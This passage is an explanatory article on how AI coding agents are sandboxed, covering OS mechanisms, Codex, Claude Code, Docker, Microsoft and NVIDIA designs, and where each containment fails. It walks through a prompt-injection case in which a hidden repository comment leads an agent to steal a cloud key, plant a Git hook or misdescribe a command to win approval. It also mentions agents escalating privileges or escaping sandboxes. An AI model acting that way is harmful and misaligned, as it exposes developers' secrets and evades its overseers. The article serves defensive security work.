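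The command still runs under the developer's account and uses the ordinary file tree. It can open a file for writing only if both the account's permissions and the profile allow it. If the rules change, Codex can generate another profile without altering any file's permissions.

Seatbelt is the easiest of these mechanisms to use because it needs no installation or administrator rights, but it is harder to check. Willison (2025) called `sandbox-exec` "grossly under-documented" when he looked into how Codex used it. Anderson's 1972 standard for a reference monitor required that people be able to analyse it completely, and outsiders can't easily do that with Seatbelt because Apple hardly explains its rules.

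### Windows

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give the agent full access. Windows already had several ways to isolate programs, and Wiesen explains why OpenAI rejected three of them.

AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, enforces a boundary around an app that declares in advance what it needs. A coding agent can't declare its needs in advance because it may run a shell, Git, Python, a build tool or anything else the task requires.

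Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. It provides a stronger boundary and can run almost any software, but Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's own tools. Windows Sandbox would need a separate setup and a bridge to the user's environment. It also isn't available on Windows Home.

Windows integrity labels mark files and processes with levels of trust. A low-integrity process can't write to a medium-integrity file, even if its user account could. OpenAI could have run the agent at low integrity and given the project folder a low label. But that label would also have let every other low-integrity process on the computer, the least trusted kind, write to the folder if the folder's ordinary permissions allowed it.

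#### The second check on every write

OpenAI instead built its own sandbox from two more basic parts of Windows, security identifiers and tokens. A security identifier, or SID, labels a user, a group or a login session when Windows assigns permissions. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no real user. Each process has a token, which records its identity and privileges.

Codex creates a SID called `sandbox-write` and gives it write access to the project folder. It runs the agent's commands under a write-restricted token, for which Windows makes two checks on every write:

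1. The account that owns the token must have permission to write to the file.
2. At least one SID on the token's restricted list must also have permission. The list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group that covers ordinary users.

Suppose a command in OpenAI's first version tried to change a spreadsheet in the developer's Documents folder. It would pass the first check because it ran under the developer's own account, but fail the second because none of the SIDs on the restricted list had permission to write to the spreadsheet. A write to a source file in the project would pass both checks. Codex also explicitly denies `sandbox-write` access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, so a command can't change these directories even though they are inside the project.

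The token also passes the second check if a folder already gives write access to Everyone. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, says that Codex can't protect such folders and scans for them beforehand.

The method also makes permission changes on the user's real disk, which can be slow to apply to a large project and awkward to revise. A write-restricted token adds no second check on reads.

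#### From an advisory block to a firewall

OpenAI wanted the first version of the sandbox to run without administrator rights, so it could not add Windows Firewall rules. Instead, it tried to make network access fail in ordinary tools. It set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address. It also made Git's SSH command exit with an error and put dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp`, which are used for remote access and copying, ahead of the real ones in the search path.

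Wiesen calls this protection "advisory," because a program could still open its own connection or call the real `ssh` by its full path.

A firewall would stop such programs only if its rules could distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. Windows Firewall can't match a rule to the extra SIDs in a restricted token. A rule for `python.exe` would block the developer's own Python programs, and a rule for the developer's account would block everything the developer runs. Blocking a port, such as the one for encrypted web traffic, would also affect other programs that use it.

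OpenAI therefore changed setup to create two local accounts for running commands, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline one. Commands still run with a write-restricted token. Because the firewall rule applies to the account, a program can't get around it just by opening a connection in a different way.

The new design is harder to set up. The user has to grant administrator rights once, and Codex has to store the two accounts' passwords encrypted, where the accounts can't read them. The harness also couldn't reliably start a restricted process under another account, so OpenAI added a small program that starts as the sandbox user, creates the restricted token, and launches the command.

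By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so a separate account would normally hide the developer's files. But OpenAI wanted the agent to be able to read whatever the developer can, so setup gives the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile and several system folders. The offline account therefore restricts the agent's network access, but the agent may still be able to read secrets in the profile.

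The first version remains available as a fallback for people who can't grant administrator rights, but OpenAI warns that its network isolation is weaker. Microsoft now also has an operating-system sandbox called Microsoft Execution Containers.

### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Codex uses a similar set of rules on all three systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gave these defaults for a Git repository:

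- **Writes:** Commands can change files in the project folder. OpenAI's *Permissions* adds the system's temporary directories.
- **Protected directories:** `.git` and `.codex` stay read-only, so a command can't install a Git hook or change Codex's project settings. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Profiles*, also lists `.agents`.
- **Reads:** Commands can read almost anything that the user's account can read.
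- **Network:** Commands have no network access.

OpenAI allows broad reading because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings all over the machine. It acknowledges that configuration files with API keys may also be readable. The network block stops a command from uploading them directly, but also stops legitimate downloads.

Users can restrict which files Codex can read. OpenAI gives an example profile that denies access to the whole disk, then allows the project folder and a minimal set of system paths. Users can also deny access to files that match a pattern, such as those ending in `.env`, where developers often keep keys. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to limit how many levels of folders it searches. Codex would then miss matching files in deeper folders.

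A profile written from scratch can lack protections that the built-in one includes. OpenAI advises users to extend the built-in profile, which keeps `.codex` read-only unless the user overrides it.

Codex's defaults come close to NVIDIA's three mandatory controls. They block the network completely and most writes outside the project folder. Their protection of configuration files, the third control, is less complete, because NVIDIA's list of dangerous files includes some for other tools, such as `.cursorrules`, that the Codex documents don't mention as protected. OpenAI's sample profile adds a separate rule for `.devcontainer`, a folder of settings that code editors use.

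Claude Code uses the same mechanisms on macOS and Linux, but it handles the network differently.

| | Codex | Claude Code's command sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Automatically in the default permissions mode | The user chooses a mode with `/sandbox` |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap |
| Windows | Restricted token, separate accounts and firewall | Only inside WSL2, which runs a Linux kernel on Windows |
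| Writes | Project folder and temporary directories | Project folder and a temporary directory |
| Reads | Most of what the user can read | The whole computer except certain denied directories |
| Network | Off | Through a proxy outside the sandbox, with approval for each new domain |

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the internet only by connecting through a local socket to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the destination. The first time a command needs a new domain, Claude Code prompts the user. In auto mode, the model lists the sites the command needs and the classifier checks them. The kernel still forces the command to use the proxy, but a model helps determine where the proxy may connect. Codex blocks network access by default, so this decision doesn't arise until someone turns the network on.

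Claude Code's arrangement is more convenient because a developer can allow a package site without reconfiguring the sandbox. But it also brings back the prompts that users tend to approve. According to Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, Claude Code may also retry a command outside the sandbox.

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex don't cover everything the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands. Anthropic says that built-in tools, hooks and MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools) run outside it. To cover those too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime or a container. OpenAI lists connectors to other apps, MCP servers and browser control among the parts of Codex that have their own controls. If an MCP server runs under the developer's account with no sandbox, the agent can use it to read a file that a sandboxed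 shell command could not read.

### The cloned repository under these limits

Suppose the developer with the failing test had used Codex with its default settings, and the model had still followed the hidden comment. The model would have issued the same command to read and upload the key, but the harness would have started it inside the sandbox.

The command can open the key file because the default allows broad reads, but its attempt to contact the attacker's server fails. On Linux the command may have no outside network access, on macOS the Seatbelt profile denies the connection, and on Windows the firewall blocks the offline account. The same thing happens if the code that attempts the theft is in `conftest.py` and the harness runs only `pytest`.

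The agent can still repair the test by editing the source code in the project folder, running pytest and reading the result. But if the project needs a package that isn't installed, the download fails. According to course slides from UT Austin, installs don't work until students switch the network on.

The table shows the result of each step under the default settings and two others. In the middle column, the developer has turned on network access without restricting destinations. In the last column, the developer has allowed connections only to the package site and denied reads of `~/.aws`.

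| Action | Default | Network fully on | Package site only, `~/.aws` denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source code and run the test | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Download a missing package | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the cloud key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Send the key to the attacker's server | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Send the source code to the attacker's server | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
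| Install a Git hook | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Turning on network access therefore makes the original theft possible again, even if the developer only wanted to install a package. OpenAI notes that Codex then allows full network behaviour by default, so the user has to add domain rules to restrict it.

The developer can also let the theft succeed without changing any setting. When a command needs more access than the sandbox allows, Codex may ask the developer to approve it. The agent could describe the failed upload as a step in configuring the test environment, as the hidden comment does. If the developer approves, the command may run without the limits that stopped it before.

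Even if the upload fails, the key may still leak. If the agent prints the file, the harness adds the contents to the message list and sends them to the company that runs the model. The harness can do this because its connection is outside the sandbox. A command could also copy the key into a file in the project folder, which the developer might later publish with the repaired test. Denying access to `~/.aws` would prevent both leaks, because no sandboxed command could read the key from that file.

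This trace shows what should happen under the documented rules and is not based on tests of the products. It assumes that the sandbox started properly and that no program outside it acts for the agent.

### Sandlock

The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code mostly apply rules set before a command runs. Wang and Zheng think agent work needs rules that can also change during the run, so they built Sandlock, an open-source process sandbox for Linux.

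An agent's commands are awkward to confine for several reasons. An agent may start short commands dozens of times a minute, so a startup delay that nobody would notice with a server becomes annoying. The commands run on the machine that holds the developer's SSH keys and source code, often under an account that can't freely use administrator rights. Some need network access, and the steps of a single task deserve different amounts of trust.

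Nobody knows in advance which commands an agent will run. It might run `npm install`, which needs the network to download packages for a JavaScript project, and then run tests that may not need the network. A single network rule for the whole run would either block the installation or leave the network open during the tests.

Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel the rules that it already has enough information to apply. Landlock restricts which folders the command can read or write and which TCP ports it can use, and seccomp blocks system calls that the command should never make. The kernel applies these rules without further help.

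For the rest, Sandlock uses a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. Suppose the policy allows connections to one server only:

1. The command makes a system call to connect to an address.
2. The seccomp filter makes the kernel pause the call and notify the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory and checks it against the allowed destinations.
4. If the address is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy. Otherwise it returns an error.

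The copy prevents a known kind of attack. A program can have several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. If the supervisor checked the address and then let the original call continue, a second thread could replace the address before the kernel read it, and the kernel would connect to an unchecked server.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a command runs. For example, developers can write a function that cuts off the network when it detects that the test runner has started. Wang and Zheng warn that a hostile program can rename itself to avoid detection by name, so the function should only decide when to apply a limit, and Landlock, seccomp and the network checks should enforce it.

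Sandlock uses the same design for two other features. It can hold a command's file changes in a separate layer, which the harness can keep or discard when the command ends. It can also run the steps of a task in separate sandboxes connected by a pipe, which passes the output of one program to the next. One step might read private data without network access, while another contacts an online service without access to the private files. An injected instruction in one step then can't use the other's permissions, although it can still affect the data that goes through the pipe. The developer has to work out how to divide the task, and some steps may need both kinds of access.

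#### How much it slows commands down

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. They compared it with running programs directly and with Docker, which runs programs in containers that have their own namespaces and files but share the host's kernel. Redis, in the table, is a database that keeps its data in memory.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
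|---|---|---|---|
| Start a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed with no sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed with no sandbox |
| Redis delay that 99% of requests stay within | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Send a small message and get a reply, with each message checked | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs (no such check) |

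An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute would spend about 0.2 seconds per minute starting them in Sandlock, or about 8 seconds if it started a new Docker container for each one. A harness can avoid most of the Docker startup time by keeping one container open for the session, so the difference matters most when each command needs a fresh sandbox with its own rules.

The Redis result is less relevant to coding agents than it looks, because Redis keeps its data in memory and rarely opens files, while a software build may open thousands. Wang and Zheng also ran this test with Sandlock's default static rules, which the kernel applies without the supervisor. The feature that holds back file changes sends many file operations through the supervisor by default, and the Redis figures don't include that added time. The message test shows that each trip through the supervisor takes longer, though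 35 microseconds is negligible beside a request to a language model, which can take several seconds.

Other sandboxes are also fast enough for many commands. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, reports a delay of 50 ms per call for bubblewrap and 110 ms for Seatbelt in its own product. Wang and Zheng list about 30 ms for bubblewrap and a similar tool. The figures come from different machines and setups, so they don't show which sandbox is fastest.

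Wang and Zheng also tested whether Sandlock enforces its rules, and it did in all ten cases. For example, it refused a read outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted server. These were simple tests of known rules, and nobody tried to break out. Python, Node, `make` and pytest ran without modification once they had access to their temporary folders, but the paper doesn't include a systematic survey of other tools.

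Sandlock's threat model treats the host's kernel, the supervisor and the harness as trusted. It excludes kernel bugs, and an agent that exploits one could escape every rule the kernel enforces. Bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp and Seatbelt share this weakness because the agent's commands make system calls to the same kernel as the developer's other programs. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

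## What do a separate account, a virtual machine or a remote machine add?

A command in a process sandbox still uses the developer's computer and kernel and, outside Codex's Windows sandbox, normally the developer's user account. A separate account gives the agent its own permissions, a virtual machine gives it its own kernel, and a remote machine keeps it off the developer's hardware.

Whether an agent runs under a separate account, in a virtual machine or on a remote machine, it needs access to some files, services or accounts to do its work. An agent that tidies a user's documents, for example, has to open them. A stronger boundary doesn't protect what is shared with the agent.

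### A separate account and desktop

Windows' agent workspace feature gives each agent a standard user account without administrator rights and a Windows session with its own desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the preview version, which is used by Copilot Actions, an agent that operates programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

An agent of this kind needs a desktop. On the user's own desktop, it could see every open window and type into any of them. In a separate session, the agent can fill in a spreadsheet while the user writes an email. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), sessions also have separate clipboards and input devices, so the agent can't read a password the user has copied.

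The agent's account has limited access to the user's profile folder, but the agent can ask to read and write six folders inside it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Preview versions since December 2025 ask the user for consent by default, and the user can set each agent to "always allow", "ask every time" or "never allow". These settings cover the six folders as a group, so a user who wants help with one spreadsheet in Documents also has to give the agent access to Pictures. The agent can also use any program installed for all users and open any folder that all accounts can open.

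An agent in this workspace couldn't read the cloud key of the developer with the failing test. The `.aws` folder is in the developer's profile but outside the six shared folders, so a command that tries to open it gets an error. But the repository has to be somewhere the agent can reach. If the developer keeps it in Documents, the agent can also reach everything else there. Neither of Microsoft's 2025 descriptions of the feature mentions a limit on outgoing connections, so an agent could presumably send those files anywhere.

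The feature is off by default, only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft warns users that prompt injection through a document or the screen, which it calls cross-prompt injection, could lead the agent to leak data or install malware. A separate account can't stop a model from following injected instructions, and the Downloads folder, where a malicious document is likely to arrive, is in the same group as the private files an attacker might want.

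The preview has a known problem because Windows treats the agent as another user. If someone shuts down the computer during a Copilot Actions conversation, Windows may warn that someone else is still using it.

Hazmat, an open-source tool for coding agents, shares much less. As Help Net Security's *Hazmat* explains, the agent gets a separate account with its own home directory, and the user shares only the project folder. On macOS, Hazmat starts a session in four steps, with a firewall rule already in force:

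1. It backs up the project.
2. It builds a sandbox policy for this session.
3. It switches to the agent's account.
4. It starts the harness.

Step 3 gives the developer's keys a second protection. If the sandbox policy contains a mistake, the agent's account still can't open a key file whose permissions exclude other accounts. Neither protection can stop the agent from ruining the project, because the agent has to be able to change it. The backup lets the developer restore the project if that happens.

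Before the session starts, the user can run a command that shows which folders the agent can read and write, whether it can use the network and whether a backup will run. Hazmat also includes a demonstration in which a confined command writes a file in a throwaway project and then fails to read a private key in the user's home directory. The demonstration can be repeated in about a minute and confirms that the ordinary rules work on that computer. It doesn't show how well Hazmat would withstand an attack, and neither does the project's formal specification, which describes the design rather than the installed program.

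### What a separate identity is good for

If an agent shares the developer's account and an important file disappears, the system's records may show only that the developer's account deleted it. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) lists several advantages of giving the agent its own account, which makes it a separate principal. Programs that the agent starts run under its account, so Windows can distinguish the agent's work from the user's. The user can share a folder with the agent as they would with a relative or co-worker, and can later withdraw the permission without affecting their own access. Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted signature, which lets it block bad agents.

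The records can show that the agent's account deleted a file, but not whether the user requested it, the model misunderstood, or an attacker planted the instruction. Anthropic points out that when a hijacked agent steals data through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) therefore proposes linking the user's request, the model calls, the tool calls and any approvals in a single record. The paper covers agents that manage Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers that run containers) and reports no measurements of how well its design works.

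A separate identity can also create a new confused deputy. Suppose a company's agent is allowed to read the payroll database, and any employee can give the agent tasks. An employee with no access to payroll could ask the agent for a colleague's salary. If the database checks only the agent's identity, it will return the salary.

Podala Narasimha proposes sending a token that names both the employee and the agent, and allowing only what both may do. The database would refuse the request because the employee has no permission to read payroll. In Hardy's story, the same rule would have kept the user from overwriting the billing file through the compiler. But it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its own usage statistics, because the user had no permission to write there either. An agent that keeps records or does other work of its own needs some authority that doesn't come from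 the user, and the system has to track which authority each request relies on.

Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mix of the two. Its Claude Cowork, described below, gives the agent a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's.

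A separate local account also doesn't give the agent a separate identity online. If the agent signs in to the user's email with the user's password, the email provider treats it as the user. 1Password, which sells a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and became alarmed at how much it could access. The customer moved it to a separate Mac mini and gave it its own email address and password-manager account, as if it were a new employee. 1Password has a commercial interest in agents having accounts, but the example shows that, in practice, a separate identity requires a new account for every service the agent uses.

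### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026, Microsoft announced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a set of containment methods that use one policy format. A developer lists the files and network destinations a program needs, and MXC turns the list into rules for the chosen type of container. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent is allowed to edit the site's code but only to read the production server's configuration. If it tries to change the configuration as the quickest solution, Windows blocks the write.

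MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, but not every part of the June plan was ready. The table's last column draws on Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, a French news report on the release.

| Type | What the agent gets | In June 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Restricted file and network access on the user's system | Early preview | Available on Windows 11, macOS and Linux |
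| Session | A separate Windows account and desktop | Early preview, without an interactive desktop | Available on Windows |
| Linux container | Linux tools inside WSL, Windows' Linux environment | Planned | Available |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel | Planned | Experimental |
| Cloud PC | A separate machine in Microsoft's cloud | The service was available, but connecting it to MXC was only planned | Not among the container types listed |

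MXC's strongest local boundary, a separate kernel, is thus its least finished. Companies can't yet rely on a stable version of it to run hostile code on their employees' PCs.

Process containers use the mechanisms covered in the previous section. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* lists Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux and technology based on AppContainer on Windows. OpenAI rejected AppContainer because a coding agent's needs are unpredictable. MXC helps with this problem by recording what a program tries to use. Its learning mode blocks forbidden operations and reports them, while its permissive mode records them but lets them through. Clubic notes that these reports exist only for process containers on Windows.

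Developers have to read the reports carefully before turning them into rules. If a planted instruction makes the agent open a cloud key file during a permissive run, that file appears in the report alongside the compiler and the libraries. A developer who allows everything in the report would also allow the key to be stolen.

The identity features are also behind schedule. The June announcement described containers whose activity Windows would attribute to a local identity or to one from Microsoft Entra, the service that manages company accounts. Session containers have distinct accounts, but the October announcement said that Entra would "soon" help distinguish agents from people, and Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft left these identity controls for later. Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reports that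 the policies for controlling process containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, were also still to come.

In late November 2026, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still described Entra's part as yet to come. In its example, a coding agent runs in the developer's own session, and only the agent's tool calls and code run inside containers. Microsoft says Windows can tag the agent's processes so that administrators can identify them. The tags help with records, but they don't give the agent an account with different permissions from the developer's.

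### Why a second kernel matters

A kernel flaw that defeats a process sandbox can defeat separate accounts and sessions as well. An attack might go like this:

1. A program in the sandbox makes a permitted system call with unusual arguments that trigger a bug.
2. The bug lets the program overwrite part of the kernel's memory, where the kernel keeps each process's account and restrictions.
3. The program changes its own entry to an administrator's and opens the cloud key.

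Ordinary containers have the same weakness because they share the host's kernel, as Podala Narasimha notes. Even without an attacker, an overzealous agent might try to gain administrator rights just to finish its task, according to a talk summary from the 2026 AI Engineer conference. Microsoft cites language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for adding microVMs to MXC.

In a virtual machine, the agent's programs make system calls to a guest kernel that serves only that machine. The hypervisor gives the guest its own portion of memory and simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. The processor stops the guest from reading or changing the host's memory outside that portion.

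An attacker who exploits the guest kernel becomes the administrator of the virtual machine. To reach the developer's other files, the attacker needs a way out of the virtual machine, such as a bug in the hypervisor or in a simulated device. A microVM has only a few simulated devices, while an ordinary kernel accepts hundreds of kinds of system call, so the attacker has less code to search for mistakes. However, the hypervisor becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the host's kernel usually remains part of it because the hypervisor relies on that kernel.

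The guest is also easier for an agent to work in. A process sandbox has to block many operations an agent may need, such as installing system software. In a virtual machine, the developer can give the agent administrator rights to do these things, because those rights apply only to the guest.

### Docker Sandboxes

Besides ordinary containers, Docker now offers microVMs for coding agents, called Docker Sandboxes. Each microVM has its own kernel and its own copy of Docker's software, and the agent can install packages and start containers freely inside it. Docker's *Security model* lists what can still pass between the microVM and the host, including the project folder, approved network connections and calls to MCP servers. API keys stay on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests.

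The developer's protection depends heavily on how the agent gets access to the project folder. By default, the `sbx run` command makes the current folder writable inside the microVM, so the agent edits the developer's real files. Docker warns that some of these files, including Git hooks, build files and code editor settings, run automatically during normal work.

Suppose the hidden comment in the cloned repository contains an instruction to install a Git hook, and the agent writes the hook to the shared `.git` folder from inside the microVM. When the developer later saves a change with Git on the laptop, Git runs the hook there under the developer's account. The hook can then read the cloud key without any attack on the hypervisor. The developer may not notice the hook before it runs because `git diff`, the usual command for reviewing changes, doesn't show the contents of `.git`.

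Codex's process sandbox would have blocked the write to the hook because its default rules make `.git` read-only. On this route, a process sandbox with that rule, though a weaker kind of boundary, protects the developer better than a virtual machine with a writable folder.

Docker's clone mode closes the route. The microVM gets the repository as a read-only folder, and the agent works on a private copy. When the developer fetches the agent's changes, Git leaves out hooks but includes changes to build files, so the developer still has to review those files before running them. The agent can still read any secret in the repository.

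Docker Sandboxes keep installed packages and other changes when they restart. The agent does not have to set up its tools again, but anything harmful that an earlier task left behind also remains. Sandboxes can also share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts for agents. The store is read-only by default. If the user makes it writable, an agent in one sandbox can change a script that an agent in another will run. Docker says that these sandboxes are then within the same trust boundary.

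### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Anthropic designed Claude Code's approval prompts for developers, who can read a shell command and judge the risk. Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to do that, so it gave Cowork an always-on boundary that uses the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows.

The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. It can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selected and `.claude`. Credentials stay in the host's keychain. Anthropic offers three levels of access to a mounted folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The last suits an agent that sorts or edits documents, although the agent could still damage a document by overwriting it.

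Symbolic links, files that redirect a program to another path, complicate mounting only one folder. A link inside the selected folder might point to `~/.aws`, where AWS keys are usually stored. If the software checks only the link's own location, it will accept the path and the agent will get the keys. Anthropic says the software has to follow the link before checking where it leads.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent, including the harness, ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic saw a security benefit in this because, unlike Claude Code, this version had no process on the host that could authorize a command to run outside the isolated environment.

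Anthropic later moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine, because any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Now, if the machine fails to start, Claude can still answer the user and help find the problem. Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the agent's code can use.

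That is a reasonable claim about the agent's code, but the original argument for running nothing outside the virtual machine no longer applies. The loop now runs on the user's computer, where it reads the output of untrusted programs and the text of untrusted documents. A bug in the loop could expose the host directly, and the user has to trust the loop to send every command to the virtual machine. Anthropic has published no test that compares the two versions, so outsiders can't judge how much the change reduced security.

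Keeping the loop apart from the code it runs can also improve security, because hostile code that takes over the virtual machine can't directly alter the loop. In Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's cloud service for keeping computer systems running, the tools run in a microVM and the reasoning loop runs elsewhere. The loop isn't on the customer's own computer either, which avoids Cowork's added risk.

#### Tool servers on the host

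Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some had to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database, so they could not have worked inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now treats a local MCP server like any other program a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

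Docker Sandboxes also leave local MCP servers on the host, and Docker tells users to treat them as trusted. If one of these servers offers a tool that opens any file the user can open, the agent inside the virtual machine can use it to read the cloud key. The hypervisor does not stop this, because the server opens the file on the host.

Windows is stricter with tool servers, which Cowork and Docker leave outside their isolation. Microsoft says that MCP servers from Windows' own registry run by default in a separate session under an agent account, with access only to approved resources. This boundary still relies on the shared kernel. A server that needs a local database also requires a specific permission, and this kind of inconvenience led Anthropic to move its servers out.

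### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records which programs start, which files they open and which network addresses they connect to, and it alerts the security team to suspicious patterns. When an agent runs in a process sandbox or under a separate account, EDR software on the computer can monitor it like any other program.

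With Cowork, a company's security software sees only a single process, the hypervisor. It can't inspect the files and programs inside the virtual machine, because the boundary that confines the agent also blocks the security software. If an agent started to search the selected folder for passwords, the software might not detect it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

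Software running inside the guest can restore some visibility into it. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports that Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, can now record the programs, files and network connections inside WSL's Linux containers and link them to the Windows computer hosting the containers.

An agent that gains administrator rights in the virtual machine may be able to stop a monitoring program running there or falsify its records. Network records from outside the virtual machine are harder to tamper with but contain less detail. A company with strict requirements needs both kinds of monitoring. If it can't monitor the virtual machine, it may prefer to run the agent in an ordinary account that it can monitor.

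### Agents on a remote machine

A remote machine keeps the agent off the user's computer and away from the user's other files and keys. In the failing-test example, the cloud key would stay on the laptop unless the developer copied it over. The developer still has to send the source code to the remote machine, and the agent can leak anything sent there.

Claude's chat product, claude.ai, runs code in this way. Each session gets a container with temporary files on Anthropic's servers, and no code runs on the user's computer. The container uses gVisor, a program that runs between the agent's code and the server's kernel. Podala Narasimha explains that gVisor handles the container's system calls itself, as a second kernel would, so less of the server's kernel is exposed to attack. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor. The usual alternative is a full virtual machine,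 which gives each container or group of containers its own complete guest kernel.

Moving the code to a server changes whom the boundary protects. With claude.ai, Anthropic aims to protect its own infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. A kernel exploit on a laptop endangers one person's files, but on a shared server it could expose the data of everyone whose code runs there. Anthropic says most of the preparation for claude.ai was therefore traditional security work, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services.

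The temporary container also limits the agent, which can analyse an uploaded spreadsheet but has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's own files. OpenAI offers developers a hosted workspace that can store files and runs the model's commands in an isolated container. VentureBeat reports that the container runs Debian, a version of Linux, and includes several programming languages, network access and a folder for persistent storage. Developers can use it for jobs that produce intermediate files without running the commands in their own software or building a sandbox.

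Agents that work for days are another reason to use a remote machine. The AI Engineer talk summary mentions a photograph of a laptop with its lid held open to keep its OpenClaw agents running. Some users rent servers or hosted Mac minis so they don't have to keep a laptop awake. United Nations University describes a hosted version of OpenClaw for organizations that gives each user an isolated workspace with single sign-on and an audit trail.

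#### A pool of cloud PCs

Windows 365 for Agents provides whole Windows computers in Microsoft's cloud. Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026) explains that a company groups its cloud PCs into pools. An agent checks out a PC, completes a task and returns it, and the service resets the PC before another agent uses it. A harmful program therefore shouldn't survive into the next task.

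Each agent in the cloud service has its own Entra identity, and the audit logs distinguish its actions from a person's. As of late November, Microsoft was still promising this kind of attribution for agents on local Windows PCs.

A person can take control of a cloud PC during a task, for example to enter a password, and then hand it back to the agent. The agent doesn't need the password, but if the person has signed in to the company's accounting system, the agent may be able to continue in the same signed-in window. Resetting the PC doesn't undo a payment the agent made there, so Microsoft's claim that a disposable machine contains the damage from a compromised agent is true of the machine's own files but not of the accounting system.

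#### NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace

NVIDIA has published a reference design for companies that allows agents to run unattended in managed virtual machines but not on employees' laptops. Employees reach the agents through the company's sign-in system. The company supplies every machine image, installs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software inside, blocks network destinations that aren't on an allowlist, and requires a person to review changes before they reach important company records.

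NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* is unusually specific about what should still work after an attacker gets in. It divides the controls into a baseline and a later phase that adds a sandbox inside the virtual machine.

| What the attacker controls | Baseline protection | What the later phase adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example through prompt injection | Network allowlist, human review of changes, logs | Network rules in the sandbox, secrets kept out of the agent's reach, a policy check on each call |
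| An ordinary program in the virtual machine | Limits on processes, network allowlist | Limits on system calls, secrets still out of reach |
| The virtual machine's operating system | Detection of unusual traffic, a kill switch, a fresh machine image, withdrawal of the user's sign-in | Protection against changes to the policies, secrets that can be kept outside the machine |
| The hypervisor | Left to the company that runs it | The same |

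Once an attacker has administrator rights inside the machine, the job changes, and most of the baseline measures in the third row help the security team notice the attack and recover from it. A kill switch can stop the virtual machine, but it can't retrieve data that has already left. The network allowlist should help more than the row suggests, because the design enforces it outside the virtual machine, where the attacker's new rights don't apply.

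NVIDIA also refreshes the machine image periodically, which removes changes to the operating system. A record for each job defines the agent's task, tools and duration, so the agent has less authority than its user. NVIDIA describes only a design and reports no tests in which anyone tried to break into it. A company would need staff to run the sign-in system, examine the logs and operate the kill switch, so the design is of little use to a developer working alone.

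### Choosing how much to separate

A developer who mainly wants to protect personal files from a desktop agent may need only a separate account. A virtual machine makes the most sense when the agent runs unfamiliar code or needs administrator rights. A remote machine suits long or unattended work if the user is willing to send the data there.

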